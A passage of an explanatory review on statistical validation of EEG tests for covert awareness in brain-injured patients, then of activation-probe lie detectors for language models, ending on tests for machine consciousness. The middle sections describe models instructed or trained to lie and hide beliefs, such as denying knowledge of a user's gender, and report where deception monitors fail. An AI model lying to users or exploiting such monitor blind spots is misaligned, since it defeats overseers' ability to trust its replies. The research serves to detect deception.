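Only Patient 13's p-value remained below 0.05. This patient had completed just four blocks of each kind. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight blocks to call "hand", but swapping all the labels leaves the accuracy unchanged, so only 35 are distinct. The real labels gave the highest accuracy of the 35, but the test could not have produced a p-value below 1/35, or about 0.029.

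If none of the 16 patients followed commands, the chance that at least one would have a p-value of 0.029 or lower by luck is about one in three. After Goldfine and colleagues corrected for the number of patients, none of the patients' results were significant, but two of the healthy volunteers' results still were.

Goldfine and colleagues got the same result with a simpler comparison. They checked whether the strength of the EEG differed before and after the tone, one electrode and frequency at a time. They found the expected changes in all five volunteers whose data they had, including two whom the original method had missed, but in none of the 16 patients.

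### The reply from Cruse's team

Cruse and colleagues replied that two of the three patients had p-values just above 0.05, and they objected to the correction for multiple patients. They also cited brain imaging as evidence that two of the patients were aware.

The argument about p-values is partly right, because a p-value of 0.065 is weak evidence of a response but not evidence that there was none. The permutation test also has little power when a recording drifts. Some relabellings put most of the hand blocks early and most of the toe blocks late, so a classifier can separate them by time alone. The classifier has to be more accurate on the real labels, which the team had mixed throughout the session, than on these relabellings.

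Whether the correction for the number of patients tested is appropriate depends on the claim. A family wants to know about one patient, and that patient's recording is the same however many others were tested. But the study's claim was that EEG had revealed awareness in 3 of 16 patients, and a reader needs to know how many of those three results could have occurred by chance. If command-following is improbable to begin with, that would also be a reason to demand stronger evidence from each patient.

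The imaging evidence is the strongest part of the reply, because muscle activity that causes errors in the EEG is unlikely to cause the same errors in a brain scan. The scans support the conclusion that those patients were aware, but they do not fix the flaws in the statistical test that first identified the patients.

### Counting trials that are not independent

The binomial test overestimates how much evidence a recording contains. Suppose a classifier has learned nothing and labels 100 trials. If its errors are independent, it will get at least 60 right about 3 percent of the time. If the trials come in ten blocks of ten, and it gets each block entirely right or entirely wrong, it will get at least 60 right about 38 percent of the time, because it is in effect tossing ten coins.

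Real trials are only partly dependent. With m trials per block and a correlation of r between the outcomes of trials in the same block, the variance of the accuracy is larger than the binomial test assumes by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r

Patient 1 had 202 usable trials in 16 blocks, or about 12.6 per block. A correlation of 0.2 between trials in the same block would multiply the variance by 3.3 and raise the p-value from 0.0015 to about 0.08. Grouping the folds by block keeps information about the test block out of the training data, but it does not account for this correlation, so the researchers must also treat the block as the unit when they calculate significance.

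Cross-validation makes the binomial test unreliable even when the trials themselves are independent. Each trial helps train the classifiers that label other trials, so the results for different trials are not independent. Noirhomme, Lesenfants and colleagues (2014), in *Biased binomial assessment of cross-validated estimation of classification accuracies*, classified random data thousands of times and found that the accuracies did not follow the binomial distribution. Permutation tests were unaffected because they apply the same cross-validation to the shuffled data.

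Noirhomme and colleagues then reanalysed data from a different group of 16 patients, 13 of them minimally conscious. These patients had listened to the words "yes", "no", "stop" and "go" and had been asked to count one of them. Accuracy was at least 50 percent for three patients, where guessing would give 25 percent. All three results were significant by the binomial test, but only one was significant by the permutation test.

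The binomial test can be too strict or too lenient, depending on how the test data are counted. *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* reports that, in simulations for brain scans, treating each of 15 test blocks as one coin toss produced no positive results in 1,000 data sets, when about 50 would be expected by chance. Testing each block ten times and counting every repetition as a new toss greatly overstated significance.

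### Commands in random order

In their 2012 study, Cruse and colleagues removed much of the block problem by changing the task. They asked a man who had been in a vegetative state for 12 years to try to move his left hand, try to move his right hand or relax. Each trial had its own command, and no command came more than three times in a row, so slow drift could no longer closely match the labels.

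The researchers looked for the moment when the classifier was most accurate. Searching many moments makes a high accuracy more likely to occur by chance, so they shuffled the labels 1,000 times, repeated the search each time and compared the patient's best accuracy with the best from each shuffle. The classifier distinguished "left hand" from "relax" with 67 percent accuracy, which was significant after they corrected for testing both hands. It could not distinguish "right hand" from "relax".

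The commands "try to move your left hand" and "relax" also sound different, so an unaware brain might respond differently to them. The team therefore played the commands to six healthy volunteers and told them to let their minds wander instead of obeying. None showed a significant response, though all six did when they followed the commands. This control is valuable because the volunteers heard the commands, but with only six people, the true false positive rate could be as high as 39 percent.

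### How common covert command-following is

In larger studies, an estimated 15 to 25 percent of patients who show no visible response to commands do respond in their brain activity. The lower figure comes from Claassen and colleagues (2019), who used EEG to test 104 intensive care patients with acute brain injuries (described in Massachusetts General Hospital, 2020). An earlier meta-analysis of 37 studies, which the hospital also summarises, found responses on EEG or brain scans in 14 percent of vegetative patients and 32 percent of minimally conscious ones.

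The higher figure comes from *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), which combined data on 353 adults from six centres. The centres used EEG, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) or both. fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain. Of the 241 patients with no visible response to commands, 60 (25 percent) responded on at least one test.

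Another 112 patients did respond visibly to commands or speak intelligibly, but only 43 (38 percent) were positive on EEG or fMRI. In earlier studies at these centres, each with 5 to 16 healthy volunteers, 70 to 100 percent were positive. The tests therefore miss most brain-injured patients who can demonstrably follow commands, and some healthy people.

The share of unresponsive patients with a positive result ranged from 2 percent at one centre to 45 percent at another. The centres recruited different patients and used different tasks and analyses. When patients had both EEG and fMRI, the results agreed hardly more often than expected by chance. Patients' awareness may have changed between the tests, or the tests may measure different abilities, but false positives on either test would also reduce agreement.

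### A check that needs no correct diagnosis

*Covert Consciousness* (Young, Nagel and Mudrik, 2026) treats these difficulties as part of the wider problem of judging the mental condition of someone whose behaviour and inner state are not related in the usual way. Researchers can confirm a healthy volunteer's result by asking her what she did. When a patient cannot answer, the brain response may be the only evidence, and researchers must assume that it means the same thing in an injured brain as in a healthy one.

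Young, Nagel and Mudrik propose systematic validation, a finer classification of patients and minimum standards for reporting. They suggest a "ghost response check", in which researchers run an analysis on recordings made when no task was presented. Any positive result is then a false sign of command-following, whether or not the person was conscious. Researchers can therefore estimate the false-positive rate without knowing who is aware.

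A test cannot settle whether a genuine response to commands proves that a patient has experiences. Those who think it does usually argue that following an instruction for several minutes requires language, memory and sustained attention, which automatic reactions to words would not provide.

In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) reimplemented ten published analyses of command-following and applied them to EEG recordings that hospitals had made for other reasons. They marked the recordings with each analysis's schedule of commands, as if someone had spoken at those times.

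The main tests included 974 patients who had clinical EEGs, many for epilepsy monitoring. The team then applied fixed rules to 730 new patients and to 544 people in a coma after cardiac arrest. Some recordings were unusable for some analyses. In three of the ten analyses, significantly more than 5 percent of patients tested positive.

| Analysis | Rate its rule implies | Clinical EEG | New patients | Coma after cardiac arrest |
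|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfine 2011 | 5% | 23.3% | 22.9% | 11.5% |
| du Bois 2026 | 6%, before any search | 22.2% | 24.8% | 27.3% |
| Guger 2018 | about 12% | 13.8% | 12.5% | 14.0% |

The other seven analyses classified between 0 and 6.9 percent of the clinical EEG patients as positive. One of them, the 2011 analysis from Cruse's team, classified about 2 percent as positive in new recordings, which is low but above the 0.5 percent its rule implies. This low rate does not rule out false positives in the three original patients, because their recordings may have contained more fluctuating muscle activity. Where a publication did not fully specify its method, Gorenshtein and colleagues also reported the version that produced the fewest positives.

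### Random folds and a search for the best settings

The du Bois analysis is used to decide whether a patient should begin training with a brain-computer interface. It measures accuracy with many settings and at many moments in the recording, and looks for the highest value. The publication does not state whether the analysis keeps each block within a single fold, so Gorenshtein and colleagues tested both possibilities with a second version of the program on 200 recordings without commands.

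The program classified 96.0 percent of the recordings as positive with random folds and 42.5 percent with folds grouped by block. The figure was 14.0 percent when the researchers fixed the settings in advance instead of searching for the best ones.

As in the picture experiments, random folds let the classifier recognise a block from its other trials. Grouped folds prevent this, but the program still has many chances to find a high accuracy by luck. It also compares the best moment in a long task period with the best in a short baseline period, and the longer period tends to have the higher maximum.

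The publication also describes a permutation test. Whether it controls false calls depends on both the folds and the search.

| How the permutation test handles the search | Random folds | Folds grouped by block |
|---|---|---|
| As the publication literally describes it | 100% positive | 56.0% positive |
| Repeats the whole search for every shuffle | 78.0% positive | 6.0% positive |

The rate came close to 5 percent only with both grouped folds and a repeated search. Shuffling the labels is not enough if the search is run only on the real labels.

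### A correction that worked on new patients

The Goldfine 2011 analysis comes from the same lead researcher as the critique of Cruse's study, and its false calls have a similar cause. It compares the EEG's frequencies after a command with those at rest. It estimates the uncertainty of the difference with a jackknife, which leaves out one piece of data at a time and measures how much the result changes.

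The analysis computes several estimates from each command period and leaves them out one at a time, as if they were independent. Estimates from the same few seconds of EEG are related, so removing one changes little, and the analysis underestimates the uncertainty. When Gorenshtein and colleagues left out whole command periods instead, the variance was typically 3.9 times what independence would imply, which makes the standard error about twice as large.

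They finalized this correction before testing it on new data. It classified 0.8 percent of 722 new patients as positive, compared with 22.9 percent for the original version. In coma after cardiac arrest, the rate of positive results fell from 11.5 to 2.4 percent.

The correction reduced sensitivity only slightly in one test. In recordings from stroke patients who alternated between imagining a movement and resting, the original version was positive in 98.4 percent of sessions and the corrected version in 93.4 percent. But when 47 other stroke patients imagined moving either the left or the right hand, the corrected version distinguished the two in only 4.3 percent of patients. A positive result from comparing imagined movement with rest may therefore show only that a patient was engaged in a task, not that she imagined the movement.

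### More attempts, more false calls

The Guger 2018 analysis has a lenient threshold. The patient counts vibrations at one place on the body while other places also vibrate, and the classifier has to pick the right one out of eight. It makes ten attempts, and the threshold is an accuracy above 23 percent, so three correct answers are enough. Random guessing has a 1 in 8 chance of being right each time, and if the attempts are independent, it will produce at least three correct answers 12 percent of the time.

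The published rule allows two runs and accepts a success in either. If one run has a false-call rate of f, the chance of at least one false call in k independent runs is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If each run independently has a 12 percent chance of being positive (f = 0.12), the chance of at least one positive run is 23 percent with two runs and 59 percent with seven. Gorenshtein and colleagues measured 24.5 percent with two runs and 62.9 percent among 639 patients with seven. All the runs came from different parts of one recording, so the results might differ for runs on separate days.

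Repeating a test still makes sense because patients' responsiveness fluctuates, but researchers have to make each run stricter to compensate. Keeping the overall false-call rate at 5 percent over five independent runs requires a rate of about 1 percent per run. At thresholds designed to achieve this, one run of the Goldfine analysis still detected 95 percent of the stroke patients' imagery sessions. The du Bois and Guger analyses, which were tested on different tasks, detected between 2 and 30 percent of genuine responses.

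Randomizing the order of the commands and using a matching permutation test brought the false positive rate of all the analyses close to 5 percent on clinical EEG. These changes also made some of the analyses less able to detect simulated responses. The Goldfine analysis's detection rate fell by 17 to 57 percentage points.

### What command-free recordings leave out

Gorenshtein and colleagues warn that their figures are not clinical false positive rates. Their patients heard no commands. In a real test, a patient may hear every command without following any, and the brain's response to the sounds could produce false positives that would not appear in silent recordings. The original studies also tested different patients and prepared their data differently, so the figures do not show that any patient's positive result in those studies was false.

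The results also depend on how researchers turn a written description into a program. Two versions of the du Bois analysis, based on the same publication, classified 96.0 and 26.5 percent of the same recordings as positive, and their results for individual recordings hardly agreed. For the Guger analysis, the figures were 17.4 and 8.4 percent. Depending on the version, between one and four of the ten analyses had a positive rate significantly above 5 percent. The original researchers did not review the programs, and the team did not have the commercial software that some hospitals use.

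The du Bois figures also cover only the decision to start training. When Gorenshtein and colleagues required their main version to pass the publication's permutation test as well, its false-call rate on clinical EEG fell from 22.2 to 2.3 percent.

A test's success with healthy volunteers is poor evidence that it is specific. Researchers usually check that a method works by seeing whether it detects genuine responses, and all three analyses with high false-call rates did. In recordings assembled from 51 healthy volunteers, the Goldfine analysis was positive for all 51 with the true labels, but also for 14 with shuffled labels. The du Bois analysis was positive for 41 with the true labels and 15 with shuffled labels.

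### How false calls affect the estimate of prevalence

The 25 percent found by Bodien and colleagues is a share of positive results. To estimate how many patients could follow commands, one also needs the test's sensitivity and its false-call rate, f. Suppose it detects 38 percent of unresponsive patients who can follow commands, the same share as among those who respond visibly. The share who can follow commands is then

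(0.25 − f) / (0.38 − f)

| False-call rate | Implied share who can follow commands |
|---|---|
| 0% | 66% |
| 5% | 61% |
| 10% | 54% |
| 15% | 43% |
| 20% | 28% |
| 25% | 0% |

Bodien and colleagues think that false positives are rare, because their centres chose strict analyses and the tasks require minutes of sustained effort. If so, most of the unresponsive patients in their study could follow commands. That conclusion would be uncertain, because patients who respond visibly may be easier or harder to detect than those who do not. The false-call rates that Gorenshtein and colleagues found also cannot simply be used in the formula, because the six centres used different analyses and many patients were tested with fMRI.

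### Why a negative result does not show absence

A patient can be aware and still fail the test. She may be deaf, asleep during the recording or unable to understand speech. In Cruse's 2011 task, patients had to remember an instruction for up to 90 seconds, whereas a bedside examiner repeats a simple command and waits a few seconds. A patient may also follow the commands without producing an EEG pattern that the classifier can detect.

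Gorenshtein and colleagues found an extreme example when they ran another of the published analyses, Guger 2017, on data from 47 awake patients with acute stroke. The original researchers had asked these patients to imagine moving their hands, but only nine (19 percent) tested positive. Nobody could verify that the others had imagined the movement, so some of the negative results may have been correct.

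Suppose half of a group of unresponsive patients can follow commands, and a test correctly identifies 38 percent of them but wrongly identifies 5 percent of those who cannot. A positive result raises a patient's chance of having this ability from 50 to 88 percent, while a negative result lowers it only to 39 percent. If the test wrongly identified 23 percent instead of 5, a positive result would raise the chance only to 62 percent.

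These figures are for the ability to follow commands. A patient with a negative result is more likely to be aware than to be able to follow commands, because some aware patients cannot follow them. Cruse and colleagues therefore call such a result "null" instead of negative, and regard it as inconclusive about awareness.

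## Lie detectors for language models

EEG from a patient's scalp is a faint and noisy record of brain activity. By contrast, researchers studying a language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can record every number the model computes, and the same text produces almost exactly the same numbers each time. They can also tell the model to lie as many times as they like. Even so, detectors that are nearly perfect on one kind of lie often do little better than chance on another.

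### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model that many of these studies use, has 80 layers, each with 8,192 activations per token. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes one layer's activations as input. It usually multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for each token. The reply's score is the average of its token scores.

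Researchers need labelled lies to train a probe. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) describes a common design, which Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) used in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. The researchers take a true statement, such as that Pluto became a dwarf planet in 2006, and insert it as the model's reply to two instructions, one saying that the model is an honest assistant and the other that it is a deceptive one. They cut off the last five words, so that the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely, and train the probe to classify the rest by which instruction the model received. The remaining words are the same in both cases, so the probe has to rely on how the instruction changed the activations.

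Other designs let the model write its own lies. In one part of *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), a collection of lies and honest replies from four models, the user asks whether a statement is true. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), *Liars' Bench* keeps only statements that the model judged correctly under at least four neutral prompts. The researchers then tell the model to deceive the user. A wrong answer counts as a lie, and a right answer counts as honest despite the instruction.

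Researchers can also train a model further so that it lies without being told to. One such model assumes that its user is a woman, adapts its answers to this, and denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study in place of humans.

### Why a false statement is not yet a lie

On a common definition, a lie is a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model may have come to believe the claim, or it may produce the sentence as a reflex that involves no belief about the sky. It is not lying in either case, so a study that labelled the sentence a lie would score detectors against a wrong label.

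Researchers have to infer what a model believes. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's belief as what the model consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie.

Some studies don't check whether the model actually lied. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) told Google's Gemma 3 models to answer factual questions falsely, but between 29 and 41 percent of the replies labelled "deceptive" may have been correct. This didn't affect the probes' performance. For one model, the AUC was 0.998 for confirmed lies and 0.999 for the other replies. The probe had evidently learned to recognise the instruction to deceive, or possibly an intention to deceive, rather than false statements.

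Cooney and colleagues also found doubtful labels in a part of *Liars' Bench* where models answer multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. A second model disagreed with the answer key for 34 percent of the replies labelled lies and 13 percent of those labelled honest. If every disagreement meant a wrong label, and the errors were unrelated to the activations, a perfect detector would have a measured AUC of about 0.77 under the formula for wrong labels. The real effect is probably smaller, because a model that consistently believes a wrong answer is still lying when it gives a different one.

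### Models with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. They therefore trained 13 of their own, based on two Qwen models that write out their reasoning before they reply. They kept only replies in which this reasoning showed the hidden belief. For example, a model might reason that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, then reply that it has no information about the user's gender.

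The training data had included such reasoning, so the model might have been imitating the text without holding the belief. To check, the team set new tasks that depended on the belief without asking about it. One was to translate "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective's form depends on the speaker's gender. The gender models used their trained gender in 60 percent of cases with the older Qwen model and 78 percent with the newer one. The comparable model from *Liars' Bench* did so in 49 percent.

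This way of testing detectors is partly circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. To prove that a model believes something it denies, researchers need a method that already reveals the belief, so they can test detectors only on lies that at least one method can expose. Here they read the model's reasoning, which gives an advantage to any detector that reads it too.

The team tested four detectors:

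- A judge, which is another language model that reads the reasoning and the reply.
- The Goldowsky-Dill probe.
- A new "Did-You-Lie" probe, which reads the activations when the model answers yes or no to the question of whether it just lied.
- An unrelated-questions classifier, which uses the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" on 50 questions that have nothing to do with the lie.

They first ran all four detectors on 31 models of 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, instructed to answer trivia questions falsely. Each detector tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The comparison with the trained model organisms was less encouraging.

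| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, instructed lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge's median balanced accuracy was 0.82 on the trained lies, compared with 0.95 and 0.97 on instructed lies by the two original Qwen models.

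Part of the drop comes from the threshold, which the team set so that each detector flagged 1 percent of replies to ordinary requests. By the limits derived earlier, the best threshold for an AUC of 0.75 must give a balanced accuracy of at least 0.65, but the Goldowsky-Dill probe achieved only 0.52 at that threshold the team set. Its scores ranked many of the lies above the honest replies, but nearly all the lies and honest replies fell on the same side of the threshold.

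To help separate the effect of training from that of the subject matter, the team instructed an ordinary Qwen model to hide the user's gender, without training it to. The Goldowsky-Dill probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, so it fails on this kind of lie whether the model is trained or instructed to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85, which suggests that training caused its lower score on the trained models.

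### The threshold behind a 2025 result

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported much better results for their probe on Llama-3.3-70B. Its AUC was above 0.96 on kinds of deception that were not in its training data, such as concealing insider trading, and Kumar quotes 0.999. The probe also caught at least 96 percent of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the 96 percent only by setting the threshold as the released code does. The original paper describes averaging the token scores in each reply and choosing a threshold that 1 percent of ordinary replies exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the replies and chose a threshold that 1 percent of tokens exceeded. With the threshold the paper describes, the probe caught 73.2 percent of deceptive replies in a set of role-play scenarios. This correction does not affect the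 AUC.

Pooling tokens from all replies can set the threshold too low. Suppose 97 of 100 ordinary replies are 100 tokens long, with every token scoring below 1, and the other three are five tokens long, with every token scoring 5. The short replies contain only 15 of the 9,715 tokens, so a threshold that 1 percent of tokens exceed must lie below 1. All three short replies exceed it, which makes the false positive rate at least 3 percent instead of 1.

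### Detection at a low false positive rate

A company that monitors millions of mostly honest replies needs a very low false positive rate, for the same reason as an agency that screens employees for spies. Bajwa and Poesio measured how many deceptive replies five probes caught at a false positive rate of 1 percent. They trained the probes on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, using the truncated true statements. They then tested the probes on held-out statements and on two sets of scenarios in which the model has a reason to lie.

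| Probe | AUC, held-out statements | AUC, new scenarios | Caught at 1% false positives, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.948 | 0.696 | 3.3% |
| Difference of means, all tokens | 1.000 | 0.679 | 1.8% |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.996 | 0.571 | 2.3% |
| Logistic regression, all tokens | 1.000 | 0.722 | 7.5% |
| Logistic regression, learned weighting of tokens | 1.000 | 0.685 | 5.5% |

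The AUCs for new scenarios combine two sets of examples with very different results. In the smaller set of 54, the honest and deceptive replies have the same wording and only the background facts differ, much as in the training data. Four of the five probes had an AUC above 0.95 on this set. In the larger set of 742, the replies differ, and none of the five probes had an AUC above 0.706, although the Goldowsky-Dill probe had reached 0.964 on the same set.

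Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the larger model explains that gap. Model size may explain only part of the gap, since they also cite a probe that showed a smaller gain. That probe detects whether a conversation has high stakes, and its AUC rose from 0.887 on a model with 8 billion parameters to 0.916 on one with 70 billion.

### Why equal AUCs can hide different detectors

The AUC averages a detector's sensitivity over all false positive rates from 0 to 100 percent. Rates below 1 percent contribute at most 0.01, so performance there hardly affects the AUC.

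Suppose detector A scores half of all lies above every honest reply and the other half exactly like honest replies. Detector B scores half of the honest replies below every lie and the other half exactly like lies. Both have an AUC of 0.75. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, A catches just over half of the lies, while B catches 2 percent. B's false positives all come from the half of honest replies that score like lies, so flagging 1 percent of all honest replies means flagging 2 percent of that half, and therefore 2 percent of the lies.

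Two of the real probes in the table also differ in this way. Their AUCs on the new scenarios are 0.679 and 0.685, but at 1 percent false positives the first catches 7 of 398 lies and the second catches 22. In tests by Al Zami and colleagues, one detector had a higher average AUC than another across five kinds of lie (0.825 against 0.778) but caught fewer lies at 1 percent false positives (21 percent against 32 percent).

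Performance can be worse still if the threshold comes from different data. They also tested a probe on 139 lies in which Llama-3.3-70B denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question. The probe separated these lies from honest replies with an AUC of 0.936, but at the threshold that flags 1 percent of replies to ordinary requests, it detected none of the lies. The lies usually scored higher than honest replies to similar questions, but none scored as high as the top 1 percent of ordinary replies.

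### How many honest replies a test needs

With fewer than 100 honest replies, one false positive puts the false positive rate above 1 percent, so Bajwa and Poesio leave those entries blank. Even 100 replies are far too few for a reliable estimate. If a threshold flags one of 100 honest replies, the true rate could be more than 5 percent.

| Honest replies | Flagged | 95% interval for the true rate |
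|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 400 | 4 | 0.3% to 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

The figures for the five probes above are based on 398 honest replies, so four false positives determine each threshold. The difference between catching 2 and 3 percent of lies therefore means little. These intervals also assume that the replies are independent.

### Holding out a whole type of lie

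Testing a probe on new statements shows whether it works on more lies of the same type. To find out whether it detects lying in general, researchers have to leave an entire type of lie out of the training data and test the probe on it, just as medical researchers leave out whole hospitals to see how a diagnostic test would perform elsewhere.

Goyal and colleagues did both in November 2026. Each model in their study had judged about 450 statements, with 6 to 12 replies to each. They first grouped the data by statement, as diagnostic studies group recordings by person. Then they ran the same probes, without retraining, on three other types of lie:

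- Wrong choice: the model picks a different answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question from the one it gives under neutral conditions.
- Denied knowledge: the model denies knowing the answer to such a question.
- Self-description: the model claims to have the opposite character from the one it normally describes.

| Type of lie in the test data | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
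| Same type, new statements | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Wrong choice | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.74 | – |
| Denied knowledge | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.87 | – |
| Denied knowledge, compared only with honest denials | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.62 | – |
| Self-description | 0.81 | – | – | 0.79 |

The AUC averaged 0.67 on the held-out types. Wrong labels cannot explain the whole drop. For Llama's wrong choices, where Cooney and colleagues questioned a third of the lie labels, even the pessimistic correction would lower a true AUC of 0.99 only to 0.76, but the observed AUC was 0.49. The result for self-description fits the idea that probes detect the instruction to lie, because some of the prompts for that type also tell the model to lie.

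As the number of training replies rose from 100 to 3,000, the probe's AUC on new statements kept improving, but its average AUC on held-out types of lie fell from about 0.70 to 0.67. Goyal and colleagues think the probe was adapting more closely to the one type of lie in its training data. A researcher who tested only on new statements would have concluded that the extra data improved the probe.

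The average covers only three held-out types, so a fourth could change it considerably. Researchers also induced all of these lies with instructions or hostile questions. Nobody has a labelled collection of lies that a capable model told in pursuit of its own hidden goals, the case safety researchers worry about most.

### Is there a single signal of deception?

One explanation for the drop is that different types of lie share no common pattern in the activations. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue for a version of this view in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They trained probes for Gemma 2 9B with many pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, some describing specific types of deception such as concealment or bluffing, and tested the probes on ten data sets.

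The standard instructions gave an average AUC of 0.689. The best single alternative reached 0.721, and choosing the best specialised probe for each data set gave 0.797. The paper concludes that developers should decide which kinds of deception concern them and use a probe designed for each.

The 0.797 is too high, because the researchers chose each probe by its score on the same data they tested it on. When they chose the best probe on half of a data set, it was also the best on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent by chance, so specialisation has some real benefit. But in tests with 16 artificial types of deception, the probe designed for a type ranked among the top three for only eight of them. Many probes easily detected several of the types, which the team acknowledges may reflect a shared signal of deceptive intent.

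Kumar also rejects the idea of a single signal. Probes that used only the direction in which the activations vary most had AUCs between 0.61 and 0.80, while probes that used more directions had AUCs close to 1. This is weak evidence, because the direction of greatest variation may not be the one that separates lies from honest replies. Kumar's ordinary linear probes also use a single direction each, and they had AUCs of 0.998 or more.

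Kumar's stronger evidence comes from training on one type of deception and testing on another. In the largest model, a probe trained on instructed falsehoods had an AUC of 1.00 on that type and 0.15 on replies that contradicted the model's beliefs. In the second test, it scored the honest reply as more deceptive than the lie in 85 percent of pairs. The activations did differ between lies and honest replies, but in the opposite direction from the training data.

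By contrast, *Rift* (2026), a study of smaller models, reports probes that transfer between model families and between two ways of eliciting lies, role-play and a bluffing game. A probe trained only on English lies had an average AUC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. However, the models were instructed to tell all of these lies, so the probes may have detected an instruction to deceive that was common to every language.

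### Or is the training data too narrow?

The other explanation is that a general signal exists, but researchers train probes on too few kinds of lie to find it. A probe may then rely on features that are unrelated to lying in other settings.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) show how much information the standard training data can miss. Their basic probe had an AUC of 0.13 or 0.14 on the denied-knowledge replies, depending on the layer. When they trained a new probe on half of those replies and tested it on the other half, the AUC was about 0.95. The activations therefore contain information that separates the two groups.

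That information may not be about honesty, because the lies and honest replies answer different questions. Al Zami and colleagues found another confound in the denied-knowledge data for Llama. Nearly all the lies deny knowledge and most honest replies do not, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUC of 0.916 without using any activations. The team therefore compared replies that all read "I do not know the answer," 78 of them lies and 112 honest. On these, three detectors built from honest and deceptive role-play had AUCs of about 0.72, no better than the best of a large set of random directions. A detector built to recognise whether the model knows an answer reached 0.79.

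Broader training data helps in some cases. Kumar's probes lost much of their accuracy when the models answered in the style of a pirate or a poet. After Kumar added four styles to the training data, the average AUC on four other styles was about 0.98, but all the lies were still of one type.

As researchers add types of lie to the training data, the AUC on a left-out type should keep rising if narrow training is the problem, but soon level off if the types have little in common. On Llama-3.3-70B, Al Zami and colleagues found that probes trained on one data set averaged 0.73 on the others, while probes trained on all but one averaged 0.85 on the one left out. Without the denied-knowledge data, the second average was 0.915. This favours the narrow-training explanation for most types of lie, though not for denied knowledge.

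Varying only the instructions seems to help less. Cooney and colleagues retrained the Goldowsky-Dill probe with more varied sets of instructions from Natarajan's team and tested it on the instructed trivia lies. The probe improved on some models and got worse on others, and its median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

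## Testing machines for consciousness: no agreed cases to score against

Researchers can test a lie detector on a language model by instructing the model to lie. They have no comparable way to produce a machine that is certainly conscious, or to confirm that an advanced one is not. Without known cases, they cannot measure how accurate a test of machine consciousness is.

### Why nobody can calculate an AUC

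An AUC compares cases that have the state with cases that lack it. Suppose a test gives four AI systems scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The AUC is 1 if only the two highest scorers are conscious, and 0 if only the two lowest are. If all four are conscious, or none is, there are no pairs to compare, so the AUC is undefined.

Bayne, Seth and colleagues point out in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (2024) that if researchers had an independent way to tell which systems were conscious, they would not need the tests. The methods for handling doubtful labels in brain-injured patients require a defensible limit on the number of wrong labels, or several tests whose errors are independent, and nobody can establish either for machines.

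A researcher could use healthy adults as the conscious cases and thermostats as the unconscious ones, since few people dispute those labels. A good test would have an AUC of 1, but so would a vocabulary test. The result would not show how accurate the test is for systems whose consciousness is in doubt.

### Sensitivity and specificity belong to a population

Bayne and colleagues use command-following as an example. A brain-injured patient who follows instructions is very probably conscious, so the test has high specificity in patients. Its sensitivity is lower, because conscious patients can fail it. The test may instead have high sensitivity and low specificity for some AI systems. Developers train chatbots to follow instructions, so conscious and unconscious chatbots alike would pass.

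Some tests can't be run on machines. The perturbational complexity index, which researchers validated in humans, requires a brain that responds to a magnetic pulse. Negro and Mudrik note in *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases* that a test based on sniffing responses might suit many animals but not computers.

Researchers sometimes justify a new test by its similarity to one they already accept. For example, they justify testing patients for covert command-following by its similarity to asking patients to move. But this similarity supports the new test only in the population for which people accept the original one.

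Researchers can also derive a test from a theory of consciousness. Bayne and colleagues count at least 22 theories that scientists take seriously, and most describe healthy adult humans. One prominent theory holds that information becomes conscious when a "global workspace" in the brain makes it widely available, but does not specify what would count as a workspace in a system very unlike a brain. This approach may also be circular, because checking a theory's predictions about which systems are conscious seems to require a test of consciousness.

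### Extending tests outward from humans

Bayne and colleagues prefer a strategy that treats consciousness as a natural kind, a category that exists in nature and whose members share an underlying structure. Gold is a standard example. People first identified it by its colour and softness, and chemists later found that every sample has atomic number 79. They could then recognise gold that looked unusual and reject other metals that looked like gold.

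For consciousness, the strategy has four steps:

1. Apply several tests to people who can report their experiences, and favour the tests that agree with the reports and with one another.
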